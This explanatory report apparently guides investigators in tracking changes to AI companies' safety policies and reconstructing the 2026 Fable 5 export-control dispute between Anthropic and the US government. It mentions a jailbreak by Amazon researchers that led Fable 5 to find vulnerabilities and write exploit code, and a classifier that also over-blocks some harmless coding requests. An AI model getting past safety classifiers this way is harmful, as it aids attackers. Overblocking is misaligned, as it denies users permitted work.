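A short passage can contain several promises, and each needs its own entry because a company can keep some and break others. Under version 3.0, for example, Anthropic promises to maintain a safety roadmap, share it with all full-time staff, publish a redacted version and report whether it meets its goals.

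Each entry records the answers to six questions. The table below has a row for each question and compares the pause pledge in version 2.2 with its closest replacement in version 3.0.

| | Pause pledge, version 2.2 | Closest replacement, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model could cause catastrophic harm and adequate safeguards are not in place | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will |
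| Required action | Do not train or deploy it | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Discretion | Anthropic judges what is adequate | "Will", but Anthropic judges the argument and the size of its lead |
| Condition tied to competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same danger level without equivalent ones | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
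| Who verifies | Anthropic, with some outside expert input | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| Consequence of breach | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

Coders should read the whole sentence, not just single words, to judge how much discretion a commitment leaves the company. "Will" usually signals a firmer promise than "should", but in version 3.0 Anthropic says it "will work toward a practice of seeking" outside review of its risk reports. It could keep that promise for years without completing a review.

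The entry for who verifies a commitment should also record what the verifier may publish. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore cannot check METR's conclusions for themselves.

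The next step is to match each promise with its counterpart in the following version and code the change:

- **Stronger:** the company must do more or has less freedom to refuse. New promises belong here.
- **Weaker:** the company must do less or has more freedom. Deleted promises belong here unless the company has already fulfilled them.
- **Narrower:** the same duty applies in fewer cases.
- **Moved:** the same duty now sits in another section or document.
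- **Unclear:** the change points both ways, or its effect depends on how the company reads a term.

If a company rewords a promise without changing its meaning, the change does not need a code. A change weakens the promise if some action would have broken the old version but complies with the new one.

Two people should code the changes independently, ideally without knowing what deals the company was negotiating at the time, because a coder who suspects a bargain may be quicker to see retreats. Simple agreement between them overstates reliability, since two people guessing would sometimes choose the same code. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

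κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of promises the coders agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose they agree on 32 of 40 promises, or 80%, and would agree on 35% by chance. Kappa is then 0.45 / 0.65, or about 0.69, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The results should list the eight disputed promises with both codes, because readers will probably disagree about them too.

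### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The pledge already had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to the original 2023 policy. That policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

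So the pledge was already conditional on competitors' behaviour 16 months before version 3.0 and nine months before Anthropic won its Pentagon contract. An investigator who dated the condition to February 2026 would look for its cause in the wrong period.

Version 3.0 contains no general pledge to pause. Anthropic promises to delay development only when it is clearly ahead, or when every competitor near the frontier can show that it has catastrophic risk under control. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that on the same day, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a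 deadline to relax its usage policy. The timing alone does not show whether that pressure mattered.

The next table classifies the main changes. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's graded sets of safeguards, and ASL-3 is the set the company already applied.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
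| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do | No change |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a future danger level | Recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | Narrower |
| Written case that risks from such a model are acceptable | Required | Recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
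| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | Not covered | Narrower |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Anthropic reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk | Stronger |
| Risk reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall risk assessment every three to six months, including some unreleased models | Stronger |
| Safety roadmap | None | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" | Unclear |
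| Full outside review of risk reports | None required | Required in some cases | Stronger |
| Matching a rival's better safeguards | None | "Significant effort" if the cost is comparable | Stronger |

The label "moved" should be used carefully, because a duty becomes weaker when it moves into a list of recommendations. In the security change, the text about stopping state-backed thieves still exists, but it is now in a list of things every developer ought to do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that list on its own.

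The new requirement for outside review is also narrow. Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company's leaders and trustees decide whether a report meets those conditions.

Counting codes cannot show whether the whole policy became weaker, because one lost promise may matter more than several new ones. Readers disagree partly about how firm the old pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might, though he accepts that people could easily get another impression. Williams and Freund agree that the pledge was conditional but fault Anthropic for not correcting the mistaken impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says people relied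 on the company's promises and that breaking them does harm even when the reason is good.

They also disagree about the value of a pledge that the company might never have honoured. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow. They also think the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached them, because doing so would trigger expensive duties. But they acknowledge that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which the company admits to high risk while justifying a release will not get the same reaction.

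The last disagreement is over whether more disclosure can make up for weaker duties to hold back. Williams and Freund think the reports and roadmap help to compensate, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself. In a follow-up post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Under the coding above, the policy weakened Anthropic's duties to hold back and strengthened its duties to disclose. The claim that Anthropic "weakened its safety policy" is therefore accurate if it refers to the pause pledge or future security, but misleading if it implies that the company removed safeguards already in place.

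### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and its changelog covers every revision since 2023. These were the simpler changes:

| Version | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic states that it may pause in cases the policy does not cover | No change |
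| 3.2 (29 April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Narrower |
| 3.4 | A report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication | Narrower |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public report | Stronger |

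Version 3.3, from 26 May, is harder to code. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. To meet the old threshold, a model had to "significantly help" attackers develop weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace scarce world-class experts, but the weapons need only be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19. Because the ability requirement rose while the damage requirement fell, an outsider who doesn't know which kinds of model Anthropic expects to build should code the change as unclear.

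Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research twice. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under version 3.1 (2026), the threshold is met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly have doubled the pace of progress compared with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research.

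Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year, would have slowed to 5 without AI's help, and stays at 10 with it. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, which could meet the version 3.1 test. It fails the version 3.4 test because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady overall pace may not lead to. The reason is plausible, but fewer situations now meet the test, so the change is coded as narrower. Anthropic also narrowed the test by requiring that greater acceleration "seems likely" to follow from the trend, rather than that the trend "could lead" to it.

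These details matter because Anthropic was close to the threshold. In its public August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The narrower wording had taken effect a week before 15 July. The log should record that timing, though by itself it is not evidence of motive.

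Anthropic has announced some further changes in advance. Its 19 October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Such plans belong in the log too. If a company strikes a deal with officials and then publishes a policy it had already scheduled, the deal is less likely to be the reason the policy exists, though it could still have affected what the policy says.

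### OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, adding a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This change is coded as "weaker" because the clause permits reductions that the earlier framework did not. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold, but outsiders can check whether it publicly acknowledges an adjustment. Anthropic had put its own broad exception for rivals' behaviour in a footnote six months earlier.

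The framework no longer lists all of OpenAI's commitments. When OpenAI announced its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it said the agreement included three limits, which a coder who collected only frameworks would miss. Anyone citing the 2025 clause should also check it against the current framework.

In February 2025, Google changed its AI Principles, a general statement of values. Since 2018 the principles had listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list and promised instead to use human oversight and to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Building a weapon for a lawful military customer would have broken the old pledge but could comply with the new text, so the change is coded as "weaker".

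Google signed its own Pentagon agreement five months later. That sequence is consistent with Google accommodating the government, but also with Google deciding to enter the defence market for commercial reasons. The log for Google should now include the contract's terms and Google's current usage policies, since either could restore part of the old restriction.

### Mistakes that distort the record

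Critics can mistake a renamed or completed commitment for a weakened one. Version 3.4 has no category called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" because Anthropic renamed it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and kept the definition. A simple text comparison would flag this as a deletion. A company may also remove a goal because it has met it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal to build an internal system that can defeat Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the outside testers it pays to try. The company reported completing the goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, and took it off the roadmap 13 days later.

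Relying on the company's own summary causes the opposite mistake. Anthropic's policy page describes version 2.1 as a set of "minor updates" and mentions a new commitment to re-examine its danger thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Only the changelog inside the policy, under the heading "Iterative Commitment", shows that Anthropic at the same time dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. Anthropic said the old promise added needless complexity.

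Press reports can distort a change too. The Indian Express reported that under version 3.0 Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy contains no such rule, and Anthropic is free to either continue or stop in that case.

Many promises are made outside the main policy. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for all later frontier models that were clearly more capable. A coder who had read only the policy would record some of version 3.0's reporting on sabotage as new, when it had been moved in from this earlier promise. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches, which it did not publish until March.

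Executives also make promises in essays and on social media. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November 2026 that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its scaling policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Later that month, the company's chief executive described several voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), one of these measures bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. The log should note whether such a statement describes current practice or promises to continue it, because a company can end a practice without amending any document.

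Finally, a company can change how a promise applies without editing the policy. In an amendment to its share prospectus on 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, but said it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it removed the statement about current models and said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. To catch changes like this, an investigator has to save the relevant pages and filings on a regular schedule and compare their text, even when the policy's version number stays the same.

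## Reconstructing a bargain whose terms are not public

An investigator who has established when a company made its promises still needs to know what the company was giving and receiving around that time. If part of the exchange is secret, the investigator can keep a ledger that lists each item separately, with the strength of the evidence for it, so that a well-documented promise doesn't lend credibility to a rumour about what the company got in return.

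### Keeping the ledger

Each row covers one item, such as a licence, a promise or a threat. The investigator records the date, who gave the item, who received it, the source and one of four statuses:

- Documented: the item appears in a contract, order, letter or official post, or a journalist with a copy quotes it word for word.
- Reported by named people: someone describes it publicly under their own name.
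- Reported anonymously: a news outlet attributes it to an unnamed source.
- Inferred: nobody has described it, but other facts suggest it.

Each claim has its own status, even when several come from the same article. A company's blog post documents the promises made in it, but gives only one side's account of any meeting it describes. Several articles that repeat the same unnamed official count as a single source.

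Threats and benefits need separate columns because lifting a penalty can look like granting a benefit. If an agency bans a product in June and permits it again in July, an investigator who logs only the July decision will record it as a benefit.

A final column records what each side denies, quoted exactly. In spring 2026 a newspaper reported that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies its Mythos model, on the grounds that Anthropic lacked computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was having "collaborative conversations" with officials, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic therefore disputed the reason for the objection without denying that the government had objected.

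### Testing agreements and the June executive order

The ledger should start well before a dispute, or it will count old arrangements as new concessions. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, since August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Reflecting those priorities could mean anything from a new list of tests to new limits on what CAISI may publish.

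The May agreements allow the government to test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions help testers learn what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers of qualifying models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom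 the developer and the government select together. One clause specifies that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set a deadline for releasing a model to everyone else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen partners indefinitely. It argues that leading developers may welcome this because they would help decide who gets early access. A LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, notes that a leaked earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, and predicts that the order will lead to licensing.

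The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The text is now the subject of a lawsuit. The framework was still unfinished when Anthropic released its next models in June.

### The shutdown of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

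According to an unnamed source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon needs its own row because it has commercial ties to Anthropic. The row's benefit column is empty because nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon got anything in return for its warning.

Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US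 official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night about this effect, and Lutnick said it was the goal. If so, the rule about foreigners was a legal means of shutting the models down for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can use a letter of this kind to require a licence immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also discusses whether the export rules are a poor fit. These doubts affect how serious the threat was, because a company deciding whether to refuse would have had to weigh its chance of winning in court against possible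 prosecution and weeks without its best products.

Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

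The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gives a different trigger, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. This trigger needs its own row because it would call for a different remedy. A vetted list of users might stop an intruder from using Mythos 5, but better safeguards on Fable 5 would not.

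The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an unnamed official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official, who may be the same person, told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's statement that day did not mention a request. The ledger therefore lists the request as reported by a named person, with the refusal in a separate row.

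### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Most of what the public knows about the talks comes from one unnamed US official, who spoke to Axios. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show it had solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA decided its changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. Several agency heads then approved the result.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". He did not elaborate, and he kept the right to change the list at any time.

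He withdrew the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic had agreed to find and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Reuters (in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*) and the New York Times (in a report carried by the Deccan Herald) each saw the letter and gave matching accounts of what Anthropic agreed to, so an investigator can treat the quoted wording as documented.

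Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. McChesney's theory of rent extraction predicts revocable relief like this, but an official who honestly feared a new flaw would also want the power to reimpose controls. Anthropic has told investors that similar action could happen again, according to Mint.

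### Comparing the letter with Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic published its own pledges on the day Lutnick lifted the controls. They go further than the undertakings he listed, but Anthropic says they combine existing work with new proposals, which the last column below helps to separate.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter, as quoted | Anthropic's post | Before the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | Detect and address risks | Investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and let officials test the fixes | Anthropic monitored misuse and used outside testers |
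| Future models | Work together on protocols, standards and releases | "Expanded" early access to models and their safeguards | A testing agreement since 2024; government testing of Fable 5 |
| Malicious activity | Inform the government | Report patterns of misuse and share threat reports before publication | Extent of private reporting unknown |
| Staff and computing power | Not in the quoted passages | Dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" | Amount unknown |

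Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside "government evaluators", and computing power for "government testing and research". CAISI is an obvious candidate to receive both, but Anthropic did not name it, so its benefiting is an inference. The idea that Lutnick demanded the resources as a condition of lifting the controls is also an inference. Anthropic may have volunteered them to improve relations, or planned them before the dispute.

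The company also added a safeguard called a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. It also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public knows of CAISI's opinion through Anthropic, so its status is reported by a named party. If the opinion covers the old safeguards too, it is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the shutdown. It also seems to conflict with the unnamed official's account of CAISI rejecting the first fixes.

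### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

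Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. In a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". According to The Information, Altman told staff that accepting the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. So OpenAI accepted a short delay and apparently expected a quicker general release in return.

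In this case, it is unusually clear what OpenAI would have done without the government's request. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch" and was holding a limited preview at the government's request. The government therefore changed how OpenAI released the model. But OpenAI could have kept every promise in its safety framework under either plan, so the change in release doesn't mean the government changed a safety commitment.

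### The completed ledger

The table brings together the main rows. "None reported" in the threat column means only that no source describes a threat.

| Date (2026) | From → to | Threat or penalty | Benefit or concession | Source | Status | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May | Five developers → CAISI | None reported | Models for testing | MeriTalk | Reported by named people | No dispute reported |
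| By 12 June | Officials → Anthropic | Request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | | Sacks, in Rozenshtein | Reported by named people | Anthropic calls the flaw minor |
| 12 June | Commerce → Anthropic | Licence rule, with civil and criminal penalties | | Letter, in News Times | Documented | Anthropic says the flaw did not justify it |
| 12–30 June | Anthropic → agencies | | Engineers and repeated fixes | Axios | Reported anonymously | Anthropic confirms joint work on a new classifier |
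| 26 June | Commerce → Anthropic | List of users can change at any time | Mythos 5 back for approved users | Letter, in Axios | Documented | No dispute reported |
| 26 June | OpenAI → White House | None reported | Preview limited to approved partners | OpenAI, in Cybersecurity Dive | Documented | OpenAI opposes it as a default |
| 30 June | Commerce → Anthropic | Controls can return | Both models free of the licence rule | Letter, in Spencer Fane | Documented | No dispute reported |
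| 30 June | Anthropic → Commerce | | Three undertakings | Letter, in The Straits Times | Documented, without details | No dispute reported |
| 30 June | Anthropic → government testers | | Staff and computing power | Anthropic | Pledge documented; link to the release inferred | Anthropic calls it part of a wider collaboration |
| 8 July | Administration → OpenAI | | Go-ahead for a broad launch | Center for American Progress, citing Axios | Reported by a news outlet; original source to be traced | No dispute reported |

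Another possible entry, from the commitments log, is Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed its test for automated AI research and took effect eight days after the controls ended. Both dates are documented, but any link between the two events would be inferred from timing alone. Neither the quoted parts of the letters nor Anthropic's post mentions the policy.

### Security review, licensing or punishment

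The rows for the Amazon report, the rejected fixes and the staged return fit a genuine security review. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense because officials could vet its few users. A US official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests.

The main evidence against this reading is Anthropic's finding that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. The government left those models on sale. By the Atlantic Council's count, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed that the capability was already widespread. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat it.

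Officials may have wanted time more than a fix. Transformer reported that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The June executive order gave several agencies until 2 July to start urgent work on those defences, and Lutnick lifted the controls two days before that date. If time was the real condition, which is again an inference from dates, the new classifier mattered less to the outcome than either side suggests.

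The GPT-5.6 rows are the best evidence for de facto licensing, in which companies need official permission even though no law requires it. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats OpenAI's case as the answer to whether the administration had singled Anthropic out. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). According to the New York Times report, officials also pressed Meta, the only major US developer without a testing agreement, to submit its models.

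Those who call OpenAI's agreement voluntary can point to the clause in the executive order that disclaims licensing, and to the absence of any reported threat against the company. The Center for American Progress replies that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is very likely, but the ledger should list this threat as inferred. OpenAI may also have agreed because it thought the request reasonable for a model with strong hacking skills. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", and that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

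Licensing is also compatible with good security. The Center for American Progress strongly criticises the administration but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The Center objects that an administration can use the same secret process to protect the public, favour a friend or hurt a rival.

The view that the shutdown was punishment starts from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Two days after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to remove the company, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and his satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives. Bessent, who passed on Amazon's warning, had earlier helped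 to rebuild relations between the White House and Anthropic, and the first complaint came from Anthropic's own business partner.

Lutnick addressed the final letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, instead of Amodei, whom officials had criticised. Spencer Fane takes this as a sign that the two sides negotiated around a personal quarrel. A simpler explanation is that Brown had been handling the technical talks. One source also told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside.

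The administration also restricted OpenAI, a company it was not fighting, which makes it less likely that its action against Anthropic was purely punishment. This does not rule out harsher treatment for Anthropic. OpenAI received a request before its launch and waited 12 days for clearance, while Anthropic received a legal order with penalties and lost products already on sale. Hostility could explain the difference, but so could Anthropic's reported refusal to act. Dean Ball, who had served in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

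The most useful missing row covers the weeks before 9 June. Anthropic says government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards then, and that the tests showed they were stronger than those on any earlier model. It did not say whether any agency objected to the launch. If one did and Anthropic went ahead, officials had a good reason to use force. If the testers were satisfied, officials would need to explain what the Amazon report added to make them reverse course within three days.

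### Added safety and hidden terms

Some of Anthropic's undertakings would probably make its models safer whatever the motive behind them. Testing before release lets officials find flaws before millions of people have access to the model. If Anthropic reports attacks quickly, agencies can warn potential victims. The company also said it would let officials test new safeguards independently, which is better than relying on the company's own results.

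The new classifier probably adds less. It blocks the reported technique, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker could get the same help from other models. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which could slow down people who are fixing vulnerabilities. Still, it may also stop related techniques that nobody has reported.

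Computing power for government testing would add to safety if Anthropic took it from product development. If the company took it from its own safety research, the bargain would only move safety work to the government.

Several terms could change the assessment of the whole exchange:

- whether "releases" means that Anthropic must get approval for future models, or only tell officials about them
- how much staff time and computing power Anthropic promised, to which agency and for how long
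- what would count as breaking the undertakings
- how officials chose the organisations that got Mythos 5 first
- what evidence the government had beyond the Amazon report
- whether either side made promises outside the letters, for example about the Pentagon dispute or a bill in Congress

The published undertakings may be the whole bargain, but both sides had reason to publicise promises that sound responsible and keep quiet about any that do not, so the visible terms are a biased sample. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly demand control over a model's political content as a condition of release, but it has no evidence that they did. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is a letter about the controls that members of Congress sent to Lutnick on 18 June. A full reply would let an investigator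 replace some of the rows that rest on anonymous sources or inference with documented ones.

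## Reading a government contract against a company's stated limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the wording of a contract. As Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI signed its own agreement and published parts of it. Outsiders can therefore compare some of a company's public promises with the terms it agreed to with the government.

### From a contract to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*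 (2026) lists these among the undisputed facts. Both limits applied when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Agreeing to drop the others counts as an accommodation, even though the company became known for refusing.

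On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

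Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). He pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to national security. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". An investigator may be able to check that complaint against the government's record in the court case, which includes emails in which the two sides traded draft wording.

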